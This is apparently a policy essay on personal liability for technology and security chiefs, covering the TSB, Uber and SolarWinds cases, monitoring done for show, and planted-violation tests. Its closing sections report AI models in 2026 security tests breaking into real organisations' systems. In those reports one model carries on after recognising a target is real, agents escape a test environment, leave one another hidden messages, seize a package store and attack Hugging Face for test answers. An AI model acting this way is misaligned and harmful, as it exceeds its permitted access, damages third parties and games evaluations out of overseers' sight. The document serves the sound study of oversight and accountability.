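TSB had about 5.2 million customers and ran on computer systems that belonged to its former owner, Lloyds. After the Spanish bank Sabadell made a takeover bid, TSB decided in December 2015 to move to a new platform, which Sabadell's technology subsidiaries, known together as SABIS, would build and operate. Abarca had become TSB's chief information officer two months earlier. He had previously been chief executive of the Spanish part of SABIS, so he was now supervising his former company.

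According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023), Abarca was responsible for designing and managing the migration and for TSB's relationship with SABIS. TSB planned to move most of its services in a single weekend, after which it would be practically impossible to go back to the Lloyds systems. SABIS relied on 85 subcontractors, with which TSB had no direct contracts.

Abarca had several warnings. TSB had moved a few services early, including cash machines and the mobile app, and all of them had problems. In October 2017, he and other executives reported that testing had missed some of the defects responsible and that recovery had been too slow. That month, the board heard that TSB still could not understand the risks in the services SABIS would provide. Abarca had been instrumental in postponing the migration from November 2017, and he maintained that TSB would not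 move until it was ready, but he did not make sure that TSB formally reassessed whether SABIS could do the job.

On 5 April 2018, SABIS sent him a letter about its readiness. Three of the four subcontractors it considered critical had confirmed they were prepared, after SABIS had asked them only the day before. Some tests were unfinished, but SABIS felt "comfortable" that they would reveal no cause for concern. The fourth subcontractor replied on 10 April. Nearly all of these assurances came with a list of outstanding tasks or tests.

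Abarca knew that work remained but did not ask for an updated letter or check whether SABIS had questioned its subcontractors' answers. On 17 April, he told the board in a single paragraph that SABIS was ready and that he was satisfied its confirmation "can be relied upon". The board received a 972-page memorandum recommending the migration, but not the letter.

TSB moved its systems on the weekend of 20 to 22 April. The data arrived safely, but online, mobile and telephone banking failed for many customers, and all 550 branches had problems. The disruption affected 1.9 million customers and took TSB about eight months to resolve. The two British regulators fined TSB £48.65 million, and the bank paid customers £32.7 million in redress, according to Financial Planning Today's *PRA fines TSB’s ex-information head for IT failings*.

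In April 2023, the PRA fined Abarca £81,620, reduced from £116,600 because he settled early. It was the regulator's first action for breaking the conduct rules that apply only to senior managers, according to Doyle Clayton's *PRA fines the former Chief Information Officer of TSB Bank* (2023). The PRA concluded that his conduct "fell outside the range of reasonable responses" for someone in his position. It did not find that he had been dishonest or had broken the rules deliberately or recklessly, so he was liable only for taking too little care.

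He could easily have found out that the assurances were weak by asking to see the subcontractors' replies. It is less certain that he could have found the faults themselves, which lay mainly in the system's configuration, capacity and code. The Prudential Regulation Authority did not identify a question to SABIS that would have exposed them. It did not have to, because the rule required him to take reasonable steps to make sure that TSB supervised its supplier properly, which a bank can fail to do even if its migration succeeds.

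However, the PRA investigated Abarca because the migration had failed. Hindsight may have made SABIS's letter look flimsier than it seemed at the time. But the problems with the early services and the warning to the board came six months before the failure, and someone who didn't know the outcome could have judged Abarca's response to them. Because he settled, no tribunal tested the PRA's conclusion.

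Before the discount, the PRA set the fine at 15% of Abarca's yearly income of about £777,000. After the discount, he owed a little over a tenth of a year's income. The PRA considered the scale of the disruption when it chose the percentage, but a fine based on pay cannot grow in proportion to the harm. The PRA saw no need to increase the fine for deterrence.

A safety lead would be in much the same position if a contractor assured her that a test environment was sealed. Under the standard the PRA applied to Abarca, she would need to ask which network connections the contractor had tested, when it had tested them and what remained to be done. If an earlier test environment had leaked, she would also need to ask again.

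The PRA did not accuse Abarca of hiding anything from it, so the case has little bearing on reports to regulators and is more likely to affect reports inside companies. Another chief information officer might now demand test results from a supplier and show them to the board, or might just collect more letters. TSB already had plenty of documents. Its executives had filled in a checklist backed by an electronic archive of evidence, and consultants had written more than 40 reports. Every department head had signed the same statement of readiness, except that Abarca's included an extra paragraph about SABIS.

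### Joe Sullivan and the Uber breach

Joe Sullivan, who had once prosecuted computer crime for the government, became Uber's chief security officer in 2015. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, was already investigating a 2014 theft of the company's data. Sullivan helped Uber respond and testified under oath in November 2016, including about how the company encrypted its data.

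Ten days after his testimony, he learned that Uber had been hacked again. The hackers had found login keys in Uber's private code, much as an earlier hacker had found one in publicly visible code. They downloaded data on about 57 million users and drivers, including the names and driver's licence numbers of about 600,000 people. The data was not encrypted, although Uber had told the FTC that such data was.

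Sullivan told a subordinate that they "can't let this get out", according to *Former Chief Security Officer Of Uber Sentenced To Three Years’ Probation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California. He arranged to pay the hackers $100,000 through Uber's bug bounty programme, which pays outside researchers for reporting weaknesses. In return, the hackers signed a confidentiality agreement falsely stating that they had taken no data. Sullivan informed the chief executive, Travis Kalanick, but not the general counsel, and approved further statements to the FTC that the data was encrypted. When a new chief executive asked about the incident in 2017, Sullivan told him the hackers had downloaded nothing. The new management discovered the truth, dismissed Sullivan and disclosed the breach that November.

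A jury convicted Sullivan in October 2022 of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of *misprision*, which means concealing someone else's felony. Both offences require more than carelessness. For obstruction, prosecutors had to prove that he knew of the investigation and intentionally and corruptly tried to impede it, as the Ninth Circuit explained in *United States v. Sullivan* (2025). For misprision, they had to prove that he knew the hackers had committed a crime punishable by more than a year in prison.

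If Sullivan had reported the second theft promptly, he would not have committed either offence, however poor Uber's security was. The jury did not have to decide whether he should have prevented the theft or noticed it sooner. Under a diligence standard, a prosecutor might have asked why login keys were still in Uber's code two years after the first theft.

On appeal, he argued that the confidentiality agreement had authorised the hackers' access after the fact, so there was no crime to conceal. The judges rejected this argument because access is lawful only if the company has permitted it by the time it happens. A court might similarly reject a developer's claim that a model's break-out was a planned exercise if the developer only labelled it that way afterwards.

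Sullivan also argued that he had no personal duty to tell the FTC about the theft. The judges did not decide whether the prosecution had to prove such a duty. Both sides agreed that Uber had one, and the judges were certain that the jury had also found Sullivan guilty of causing Uber to break it. So even if a law places a reporting duty only on an AI developer, a safety lead who makes the developer hide an incident from an investigation may still face liability.

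The Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction in March 2025 and refused to rehear the case that November. In his *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), Sullivan asked the U.S. Supreme Court to decide whether judges must specifically instruct jurors to look for a link between a defendant's conduct and the agency's investigation. The Court declined to hear the case on 29 June 2026 (*Order List*, 2026), which left the conviction standing.

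In May 2023, Judge William Orrick sentenced Joe Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, to three years' probation, a $50,000 fine and community service. Prosecutors had sought 15 months in prison. Orrick warned that future offenders should expect to go to prison, according to The Record's *Ex-Uber CSO given three-year probation sentence, avoids prison after guilty verdict*. He also called Travis Kalanick, Uber's former chief executive, "at least as culpable" and asked why Kalanick had not been charged, but the prosecutor declined to answer. Punishing only the security chief puts little pressure on a superior who knows of the concealment and could stop it.

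In the earlier reporting model, Sullivan faced a high *K*, the penalty for what a report reveals, because telling the FTC would have shown that Uber's statements about encryption, which he had helped prepare, were wrong. His conviction raised *L*, the penalty other managers can expect if outsiders discover what they have hidden. Suppose a safety lead is certain of a violation, and outsiders have a one-in-four chance of finding it. If *L* is 100, her expected loss from silence is 25. If her loss from reporting would be 31, including 30 for her own lapse, she says nothing. If the threat of a conviction raises *L* to 200, her expected loss from silence rises to 50, and she reports.

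That threat applies only to violations she knows about. A lead who doesn't read her logs has nothing to conceal, so Sullivan's case gives her no reason to read them. It may even give her a reason not to, if she expects that reporting what she finds would be painful. A diligence standard like the one the PRA applied to Abarca would give her an incentive to read them, but it would also raise *K*.

The case did change what Uber itself had to report, through the company's dealings with the FTC several years before Sullivan's trial. When the FTC learned of the second theft, it withdrew its acceptance of its settlement with the company and drew up a new one with additional reporting obligations.

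### Tim Brown and the SolarWinds lawsuit

In December 2020, SolarWinds disclosed that attackers had compromised one of its products and could use it to reach the company's customers. The SEC sued SolarWinds and its chief information security officer, Tim Brown, in October 2023. This was the SEC's first formal action against a chief information security officer, according to Alston & Bird (2025).

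The SEC accused them of fraud and of failing to maintain proper internal controls. To show what Brown had known, it quoted internal documents and messages:

- In 2018, an engineer described the company's remote access as "not very secure". He warned that an attacker could do almost anything before SolarWinds noticed, according to Urgent Communications' *SEC charges against SolarWinds CISO send shockwaves through security ranks* (2023).
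- In October 2018, Brown wrote in a presentation that the state of security left the company "in a very vulnerable state", as Fortune (2023) reported.
- In June 2020, while investigating an attack on a customer, Brown found it "very concerning" that the attacker might want to use a SolarWinds product in larger attacks. "Our backends are not that resilient," he explained.
- In September 2020, a document shared with Brown warned that engineers could not resolve security problems as fast as the company was finding them.

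The SEC's *SolarWinds Corporation and Timothy G. Brown* alleged that Brown knew of the company's security weaknesses but failed to resolve them. He had therefore already found much of what a diligent security chief might have looked for. He had not found the attackers, although an incident in June 2020 was, in hindsight, a clue. But the lawsuit was about what SolarWinds had told investors and the public, so the SEC could not win just by showing that the company's security was poor.

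In July 2024, Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the SEC's claims against SolarWinds. He rejected the agency's attempt to treat weak cybersecurity as a failure of internal accounting controls. He allowed only the claims about a "Security Statement" on the company's website to continue (Prager and Sarlitto, 2024, *Court Dismisses Most of SEC's Claims Against SolarWinds*).

The SEC also argued that SolarWinds should have given investors a more specific warning after two earlier incidents. Engelmayer rejected this as hindsight, according to Fenwick's *SEC v. SolarWinds*. He found the general warning sufficient given what the company knew at the time. Unlike the students in the drawbridge experiment, he had to explain in writing how he separated that knowledge from what was learned later. Doing so may have helped him avoid hindsight bias, although a single ruling cannot establish this.

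SolarWinds, Brown and the SEC told the court in July 2025 that they had agreed on a settlement in principle. In November, the SEC instead dropped the case permanently. It did so "in the exercise of its discretion", according to the SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), and did not explain what had changed. Freshfields' *SEC Seeks Dismissal of Cybersecurity Disclosure Case Against SolarWinds* noted that the agency had just appointed a new enforcement director, who signed the filing. SolarWinds and Brown agreed not to seek their legal fees. No court decided whether the Security Statement was false or whether Brown was responsible for it, though SolarWinds called the outcome a vindication.

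### Why candid writing became a risk

In the 2024 ruling on the claim about warnings to investors, the judge saw Brown's presentations as evidence that he had not tried to hide anything, since he had discussed the problems openly with other top executives. But the presentations counted against him on the claim about the Security Statement. The website described the company's access controls and password policy as strong, while presentations by Brown and others described access that was too loose, so the judge found it plausible that the statement was misleading.

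A frank memo is dangerous when it contradicts what the company has told outsiders. Morrison Foerster's *The SEC’s Risk Disclosure and Controls Claims Against SolarWinds* advised companies to keep detailed public statements about their security accurate and current. A company can also remove the contradiction by paying to fix the weakness, or by discouraging employees from writing about it, which costs almost nothing at first. Executives outside security have a similar reason to avoid written warnings, because companies that disclosed a weakness in their accounting controls later fared worse than those that kept quiet about one.

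Suppose a frontier developer announces that its staff promptly review everything its models do in testing. An engineer then writes to the safety lead that nobody has looked at the logs for three weeks. His message may be the quickest way to get the logs read, but it also shows that the announcement was false and that the lead knew. If the company's lawyers have studied the SolarWinds case, they may advise him to telephone her next time. A call would warn her just as well, but it would be harder to pass on to the people who control her budget, and if those people did nothing, an investigator would have less evidence.

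But silence is also risky for the writer. Brown's openness with other executives was part of his defence, and a memo asking for more staff would count in a compliance officer's favour under the City Bar's framework. The safety lead may therefore want such a memo on file, while her employer would prefer that she never wrote it. Informal remarks are riskier for everyone. One SolarWinds employee told an outside security firm that the company had not seen similar activity before, then messaged a colleague, "Well, I just lied," which nobody could present as a request for help.

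Brown's partial success in 2024 may have done little to reassure other security chiefs, because the lawsuit against him lasted two years. A manager deciding whether to write a frank presentation has to consider the strain and expense of a case as well as the chance of losing it.

Lawmakers could reduce the risk by barring authorities from using an internal warning against the person who wrote it, while still allowing its use against the company and anyone who ignored it. The protection would have to exclude warnings written after an investigation began, or managers could write them at the last minute to excuse themselves. It would also encourage people to write warnings just to protect themselves. A manager who had to read a hundred warnings a week might miss the serious one, just as investigators can miss real money laundering among too many weak reports.

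### How other security chiefs reacted

Judge Orrick received 186 letters from friends, family and people in the industry before he sentenced Sullivan, according to Axios' *Ex-Uber security chief gets probation for concealing 2016 data breach* (2023). More than 50 chief information security officers signed at least one. Some letters warned that the case was having a chilling effect on the profession, and Sullivan's lawyer acknowledged that many security chiefs were afraid of prosecution for just doing their jobs.

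Orrick doubted that the writers understood the facts, because Sullivan's crime was deliberate concealment, not a difficult decision during an attack. The prosecutor thought Sullivan had misled the writers. If Orrick and the prosecutor were right, security chiefs were reacting to a harsher rule than the one the court applied. Even so, a manager who thinks any mishandled breach can lead to prison might report more, avoid learning about breaches, or leave the job.

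Sullivan's lawyer claimed that the case had led companies to "err on the side of disclosure", even where the law did not clearly require it. But he was arguing for a lenient sentence and, in The Record's account of the hearing, gave no count of disclosures. Sullivan said he had told other security chiefs to demand transparency from their employers and to resign if they were ignored. After the SEC dropped the SolarWinds case, *The Sun Sets on the SolarWinds Lawsuit by the SEC* (Sivesind, 2025) described widespread relief in corporate security offices.

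Letters of support come from people who choose to write them, so they cannot show how common these fears are. A survey of a random sample of security chiefs would be better evidence, especially if it covered what they had done as well as how they felt. For example, it could cover whether they had stopped putting certain warnings in writing, how soon they now told their lawyers about a breach, and whether they had turned down a job. Readers would need to know who had paid for the survey, because a sponsor that sells insurance or security software to these managers would benefit from alarming answers.

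These cases provide little evidence of how often liability works, because each began with an incident that harmed or exposed many people and later became public. Other technology chiefs may have relied on a letter like SABIS's before migrations that went smoothly, and other security chiefs may have paid hackers to keep quiet about breaches that never became public. If the threat of punishment led a manager to test a system properly and prevent a failure, no case resulted. Each prosecution or lawsuit was also new in some way, so managers may have reacted to the novelty and might pay less attention to later, similar cases.

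The SEC's claims in the SolarWinds lawsuit depended on the company having investors in listed shares, so security chiefs at privately owned companies had less to fear from a similar lawsuit. A researcher could compare how quickly listed and private companies told customers about breaches before the SEC sued in October 2023, while the case was pending, and after the SEC dropped it in November 2025. If listed companies became faster while the case was pending and slowed down afterward, liability would be a likely cause. The SEC's other disclosure rules for listed companies would complicate the comparison, which would also leave out breaches that nobody detected.

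## Monitoring done for the record

Before TSB moved its systems, every department head signed a statement of readiness, and the migration failed anyway. A court or regulator mostly sees a supervisor's work through signed statements, policies and training records, and it is much harder for them to tell whether her checks would have caught a violation. Performative monitoring arises because a supervisor who fears liability may therefore favor monitoring she can document.

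Suppose, with invented figures, that the safety lead faces a 10% chance of a serious break-out each year, that every break-out is discovered, and that the penalty for taking too little care is $200,000. After a break-out, a court would hold her liable 50% of the time if she had no records of log reviews and 10% of the time if she had some. She can have a junior colleague sign a weekly form, which takes effort she values at $500 and prevents nothing. Or she can organise a proper review, which takes effort she values at $5,000 and cuts the chance of a break-out to 4%.

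| What she does | Effort plus expected penalty if the court cannot tell a form from a review | The same if it can |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Weekly form | $2,500 | $10,500 |
| Proper review | $5,800 | $5,800 |

A large enough penalty would make the proper review worthwhile even if the court could not tell the difference, because the review prevents some of the break-outs that bring her to court. In this example the penalty would have to exceed $750,000, or $1.5 million if only half of break-outs were discovered. A review may also turn up evidence against her, which makes the form even more attractive.

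An engineer who has spent a day reading logs should sign a record of the work, so that colleagues know which files he covered and can check his conclusions. This documentation is honest because the work would have been worth doing even if no outsider ever saw the record. Another engineer may read the same files carefully and miss an intrusion that looks like ordinary traffic. His monitoring failed, but it was not performative, because he was trying to find violations. After a break-out, a judge may find the same signature in the folder whether the signer read the logs well, read them badly or never opened them.

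### Krawiec's objection to rewarding programmes

In many fields, from environmental law to health care, American law reduces or removes liability for organisations with "effective" compliance structures. Krawiec (2003), in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*, argued that there was little evidence these structures reduce violations. Krawiec (2005), in *Organizational Misconduct*, expected these liability rules to fail because courts and agencies know too little about how well a programme works, and its outward signs are easy to imitate. Courts and agencies also tend to examine a programme after it has failed to prevent misconduct, when a sham is hard to tell from an honest programme that had bad luck.

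Her objection is a serious problem for the composite regime that Arlen and Kraakman proposed. In the earlier example, a developer expected to pay $3.5 million a year if it monitored properly and $4 million if it did not. Suppose it instead spends $50,000 on a monitoring programme that looks convincing but finds nothing. Outsiders still notice only one break-out, and the discount for monitoring cuts the penalty to $1 million. The developer then pays $1.05 million in all, far less than it would pay by monitoring properly or not monitoring at all.

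Krawiec cited a study by the sociologist Lauren Edelman and colleagues as evidence that judges defer to such structures. In 91% of the 116 American harassment decisions they studied, the court indicated that a well-crafted grievance procedure would protect the employer. The procedure actually protected the employer in only about a third of those cases, but Edelman's team found judges increasingly willing to defer.

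Krawiec preferred strict liability for the organisation, with two concessions. A legal privilege would keep the results of internal audits from being used against an organisation that cooperated with investigators. Penalties would also be lower for an organisation that could show its checks had uncovered misconduct and that it had punished the people responsible. This would reward results instead of structures, although a count of detections can hide low effort, as Buechel and Muehlheusser showed. Krawiec doubted that making directors and senior managers liable for their subordinates could replace the organisation's liability.

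She conceded that a court with enough time and money could judge a programme reliably, but she thought the cost would be extraordinary and that society was probably wise not to pay it.

### Testing a programme instead of reading about it

Soltes (2018), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Corporate Compliance Programs*, agreed that outsiders struggle to recognise a programme that exists only on paper, but thought better measurement could help. Companies often struggle to assess their own programmes too. In a survey he cited, 70% of firms tried to measure the effect of their programmes, but only half of those were reasonably confident they were doing it properly.

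Half the firms in another survey judged their training by the share of employees who completed it. Soltes compared this to judging a teacher by how many students hand in their exam papers. He also warned that if a company reports punishing nine employees last year, the figure means little unless one knows how many people broke the rules and whether the company spared those who brought in the most money.

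The US Justice Department tells prosecutors to ask whether a compliance programme works in practice, according to JD Supra. Soltes reported that when the department published a list of its questions in 2017, many firms treated it as a handbook and assumed that adequate answers would prove their programmes effective. A test that does not rely on a company's answers avoids this problem.

In *The Difficulty of Being Good* (2018), later published as *Paper Versus Practice* (2020), Soltes tested the hotlines that companies provide for employees to report misconduct. He sampled at random from 685 large and mid-sized listed American companies, according to ProMarket, and sent four invented inquiries to nearly 250 of them. The inquiries concerned manipulated accounts, bribery, harassment and discrimination. Each described a worry and asked what to do about it, so that Soltes could see whether anyone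 answered.

One company in five had at least one obstacle on its hotline, such as a disconnected telephone number or an email address that bounced messages. But more than 90% of companies responded promptly, which contradicts the claim that most hotlines are only for show. About 13% openly discouraged anonymous reports, and companies with recent regulatory violations or a higher predicted risk of weak controls were more likely to do so.

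Soltes suggested that the FBI could call a company's hotline in the same way before prosecutors decide whether to charge it. A few calls cost little, which weakens Krawiec's point about expense, at least for hotlines. But a company can answer every call without investigating any of the allegations. Soltes quoted a manager at the security company ADT, whose hotline received more than 100 allegations of fraud a year. Nobody investigated them adequately before 2014. At least seven calls over two years had pointed to one scheme, which cost ADT more than $100,000. The manager thought a proper response to the first allegation might have limited the loss to $7,000.

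### Whether programmes reduce violations

It is harder to find out whether a whole programme reduces violations. Krawiec knew of only three large studies that had tested the structures recommended in the American sentencing guidelines, and none found that those structures deterred illegal conduct.

Mathews compared the codes of conduct of 485 corporations with the actions that four federal agencies took against them between 1973 and 1980, and found little relationship. Companies whose codes required employees to sign statements of compliance, or mentioned protecting the company's reputation, had more violations than others. McKendall and colleagues found that recommended compliance structures did not reduce violations of workplace safety law. Companies with more of these structures had more wilful and repeated violations, which are the ones senior managers are most likely to know about. Both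 Mathews and McKendall's team suspected that companies had adopted these measures for show.

Compliance programmes may be linked to worse records for other reasons. A company may set up a programme because it has broken the law, and Soltes counted 530 organisations that American courts ordered to do so between 2002 and 2016. A good programme may also bring more violations to the authorities' attention, which makes the company's record look worse. Correlations that favour compliance programmes are no more reliable. NAVEX Global, which sells compliance services, reported in *Hotlines and Headlines* that firms that used their hotlines actively received 46% fewer negative news stories, but well-run companies may have both busier hotlines and fewer scandals.

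A company with many sites could produce better evidence by introducing a programme at a randomly chosen half of them. It would need to measure violations independently of the programme.

Research on training is also discouraging. Krawiec cited a review of twenty studies of diversity training. Many found that participants became more aware of the issues, but only one documented a lasting change in attitudes or behaviour.

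Root Martinez (2019), in *The Compliance Process*, proposed examining prevention, detection, investigation and remediation separately. Her example was Fox News, which relied on harassment training much as other employers did. But the human resources department, which would have received complaints, reported to Roger Ailes, the chief executive whom many women later accused. Training records would not have revealed this flaw, but an inspector could have found it by asking who supervised the people handling complaints. At a frontier developer, an inspector could similarly ask whether the engineers who read the logs report to the manager who sets the release date.

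### Incentives behind the programme

*Accountability for Flawed Corporate Culture* (Hill and Shapira, 2026) traces many such failures to a company's unwritten norms. Wells Fargo employees opened fake accounts on a mass scale even though the bank's handbook prohibited them from opening extra accounts to earn incentive pay. The bank also had a hotline and could take back bonuses that senior managers had not properly earned.

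Hill and Shapira argue that public authorities' rules too often produce cosmetic compliance programmes because the authorities find it hard to assess a company's culture. They see some promise in shareholder lawsuits against directors and officers for failures of oversight. Shareholders must still prove bad faith, but they can obtain internal documents. In a case about Boeing's 737 Max, which settled for about $240 million, the shareholders' lawyers went through more than 44,000 documents.

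Boeing's directors argued that no record showed anyone had warned them about the aircraft. The court answered that the absence of such a record could itself suggest that they had failed to oversee safety. In a 2023 case about Walmart's role in the opioid epidemic, the defendants pointed to the company's compliance programme, but the court looked instead at incentives. Walmart had offered pharmacists large bonuses for attracting opioid customers while spending far too little on monitoring.

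The reasoning in the Boeing case makes ignorance a poor defence, but directors could respond by putting safety on every agenda and recording that they discussed it. The Walmart approach is harder to satisfy with paperwork, because changing bonuses and budgets costs money. Soltes was right that high spending does not prove a programme works, but very low spending can show that it could not have worked. A judge could apply the same approach to the safety lead by asking whether her engineers lost pay when a log review delayed a release.

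Hill and Shapira acknowledge that such lawsuits have limits. Judges make them hard to win, partly to avoid hindsight bias, and directors may be too far from daily work to change it. Recent changes to Delaware law have also restricted shareholders' access to internal communications.

### A model of proxy compliance in AI

*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models how visible compliance can coexist with weak protection. A vendor supplies an AI system to a customer (the deployer). The vendor chooses its *auditability*, *t*, which is how far it lets others check the system, and its *mitigation*, *e*, which is the effort that makes harm less likely. The deployer adopts the system only if *t* reaches a fixed floor, such as a procurement requirement, and then chooses how much to monitor, *m*. The regulator's ordinary penalties depend on evidence of harm.

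In their numerical example, the chance of harm is 0.6 − *e*, and the chance that usable evidence emerges is

*p* = 1 − exp(−*t* − *m*).

The vendor's expected penalty is (0.6 − *e*) × (*p* + Δ), where *e* is mitigation and Δ stands for independent audits that the vendor cannot obstruct. Mitigation also costs the vendor *e*²/2, and auditability, *t*, costs it *t*²/2.

The vendor provides only the minimum auditability, here 0.2, because more would raise its costs and give the regulator more evidence without winning any more business. It increases mitigation only until a little more would cost as much as it saves in expected penalties, and mitigation saves little when evidence rarely emerges. The problem is worse when switching vendors is expensive for the deployer, which then cannot credibly threaten to leave, so it gains less from evidence and monitors less.

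| Setting | Mitigation | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Switching is hard, no independent audits | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Switching is easier, no independent audits | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Switching is easier, strong independent audits | 0.60 | 0 |

The best level of mitigation for society in this example is 0.60. Burnat and Davidson call it *proxy compliance* when a vendor meets the floor but mitigates less than 0.60.

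Mandatory incident reporting adds an expected penalty of *μ* × *ρ* for each unit of harm, where *ρ* is the share of incidents that reach the regulator in usable form and *μ* is the size of the resulting penalty. Suppose switching is hard, there are no independent audits, and *μ* is 0.4. If half of incidents reach the regulator, the model gives mitigation of about 0.41, compared with 0.23 without mandatory reporting. If only a tenth do, mitigation is about 0.26. Liability tied directly to harm has the same effect in the model, so an expected penalty of 0.2 for each unit of harm also raises mitigation to 0.41, even if the vendor doesn't share its documents.

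That result assumes somebody notices the harm and can trace it to the vendor. Burnat and Davidson call this form of liability a stylised benchmark. Such liability would do little about copied files if nobody had noticed the copying.

The vendor in this model produces the evidence that buyers demand and has little reason to do more, but its spending on paperwork does not take money from mitigation. A safety lead with a fixed budget has to choose between the two, so records could crowd out her checks, which the model leaves out. Documentation is also more useful in the model than in Krawiec's account, because the model's auditability helps outsiders find evidence. When switching is hard, doubling the floor to 0.4 raises mitigation from 0.23 to about 0.35, an effect that signed forms would not have if they revealed nothing.

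Burnat and Davidson modelled firms rather than individual managers, so nobody inside their vendor faces a personal fine. Their figures are illustrative. They also treat *ρ* as fixed, but a safety lead who is personally liable may hide incidents that expose her own lapses. If this reduced *ρ* from 0.5 to 0.1, mitigation in the model would fall from 0.41 to 0.26. Personal liability could therefore weaken the reporting that makes the firm careful.

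### Planting twenty violations

The planted violations suggested earlier can also help a regulator tell real monitoring from monitoring done for show. Suppose two frontier developers each spend $100,000 a year on log reviews. The first pays a skilled engineer to read the files that look riskiest. The second pays for a long policy, training for all staff and a signature on every file, so its records look more thorough.

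Outside testers then hide 20 harmless violations in each developer's logs, such as traces of a model connecting to a computer it should not reach. The engineer finds 14, and the signing programme finds three. If the two programmes were equally good, a gap this wide would occur only about once in a thousand tests. Since the budgets are equal, the difference comes from how each developer spent its budget.

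Twenty violations are enough to identify a programme that catches very little, but not to rank two decent ones. If one programme caught 12 and another caught nine, the regulator would learn almost nothing about which was better, because two equally good programmes would differ by at least that much about half the time. The testers must also count false alarms, because a team could find all 20 violations by flagging every line.

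A score of three does not prove that anyone was pretending, since an honest but unskilled team might do just as badly. The testers could check whether anybody had opened the signed files, and for how long. They could also show both developers what they missed and return three months later with 20 new violations. A team that was trying should improve, while one that only signs forms has little reason to.

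The testers should track what happens to each planted violation after the engineer finds it, since ADT's hotline received warnings that led nowhere. If the engineer finds 14 and the lead passes on only five of those she should report, the developer has a reporting problem more than a monitoring problem. Some planted cases could appear to show a lapse by the lead herself, to test whether she reports cases that might harm her. The regulator would need to know which cases were planted so that it did not investigate them as real.

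The greatest weakness of such tests is that the testers can plant only violations they have thought of. Suppose one developer uses software that recognises every familiar kind of violation but only a tenth of unfamiliar ones. Another relies on engineers who find 60% of the familiar kinds and 40% of the rest. In a test with 20 familiar violations, the software would find all 20 and the engineers about 12. But if three quarters of real violations were unfamiliar, the engineers would find 45% of them and the software about 33%. If only a quarter were unfamiliar, the software would find about 78% and the engineers 55%. Nobody knows the true share, and it probably changes with each new model.

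Developers would also learn to look for whatever the testers usually plant. Testers could reduce this problem by changing their methods each time, asking people outside the developer to invent new intrusions, or copying a recent incident at another company before its details become public. Even then, traces that a person plants may not resemble those left by a model trying to avoid notice.

Real incidents offer a partial check on how well monitoring works. Suppose outsiders discover ten break-outs in a year, and the developer's team had recorded six of them before anyone outside complained. This suggests that the team detects about 60% of such break-outs, including kinds that no tester had imagined. But outsiders mostly notice conspicuous break-outs, so the team could be detecting a much smaller share of the others.

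## What the 2026 incidents show about detection at AI developers

In 2026, AI models under test broke into other organisations' computers, much as in the example of the safety lead and her unread logs. Anthropic's models got into the systems of three organisations. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. One OpenAI model also entered a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

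| Incident | When it happened | Developer found it | Developer told those affected | Public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, three organisations | From April | 24 July | 27 July | 30 July |
| OpenAI's models, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July (OpenAI's role: 21 July) |
| OpenAI's model, Medicare portal | 18 June | Mid-August | 10 September | 23 September |

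Anthropic took up to three months to find its incidents and then three days to start telling the affected organisations. OpenAI traced the attack on Hugging Face a week after it ended and told the company the same day. In the Medicare case, OpenAI took about eight weeks to find the access and almost four more weeks to tell the Australian government.

Hugging Face is the only affected organisation known to have noticed the intrusion by itself. The two that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the Medicare breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Outsiders therefore seem unlikely to detect intrusions, and the true detection rate is probably even lower than these cases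 suggest, because nobody can count the incidents that both the developer and the affected organisation missed.

### An open connection in a contractor's test

Anthropic's models were attempting capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a practice network and retrieve hidden information. An outside company, Irregular, supplied the test environment. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that they did have access, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

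In four runs of one exercise, a model misidentified a real company as its practice target and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. A second model published a malicious software package in a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. A third scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then identified the company as real and stopped.

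The transcripts contained clear warnings. In all four runs of the first exercise, the model recognised at some point that the system was real, but it still carried on. The second model reasoned early on that if it was on the real internet, publishing its package would be a real attack, but it decided it was in a simulation.

Anthropic started its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack on Hugging Face. By the next day it had identified all three incidents, which involved six of the 141,006 runs. Reading every transcript at five minutes each would have taken one person more than six years of full-time work, so Anthropic almost certainly used software to find the suspicious ones.

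The search was quick once somebody ordered it, which suggests that the intrusions went unnoticed more because nobody was looking than because they were hard to recognise. By July the reviewers knew from OpenAI's disclosure what to look for, so finding the intrusions earlier would have been harder. But a supervisor in April could have had someone try to reach the internet from the practice machines, which takes no special insight into how models misbehave. Anthropic listed this check among those that could have prevented the incidents, along with watching the logs in real time and reading more of the transcripts.

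Either company could have made these checks, and each may have assumed that the other had. As in the TSB case, a contractor's assurance alone would not satisfy a diligence standard.

Anthropic described its approach as a "blameless postmortem", in which engineers explain what went wrong without anyone being punished. Personal liability would make that harder. The list of missed checks is the most useful part of the report for other developers, but a prosecutor could also use it as evidence against the manager who missed them.

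### Warnings before the attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI ran the test on its own systems, so its staff could read the logs without going through a contractor. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit security weaknesses. The models worked as *agents*, carrying out long tasks on their own with software tools. They escaped the test environment through an internal store of software packages, where they also left messages for one another. They then broke into Hugging Face because they expected to find answers to the test there.

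OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes three earlier warnings:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and noticed agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and the message board, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.
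- On 5 July, after the package store had crashed, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the store and blocked the weaknesses it knew about, and security tests resumed on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again the next day.

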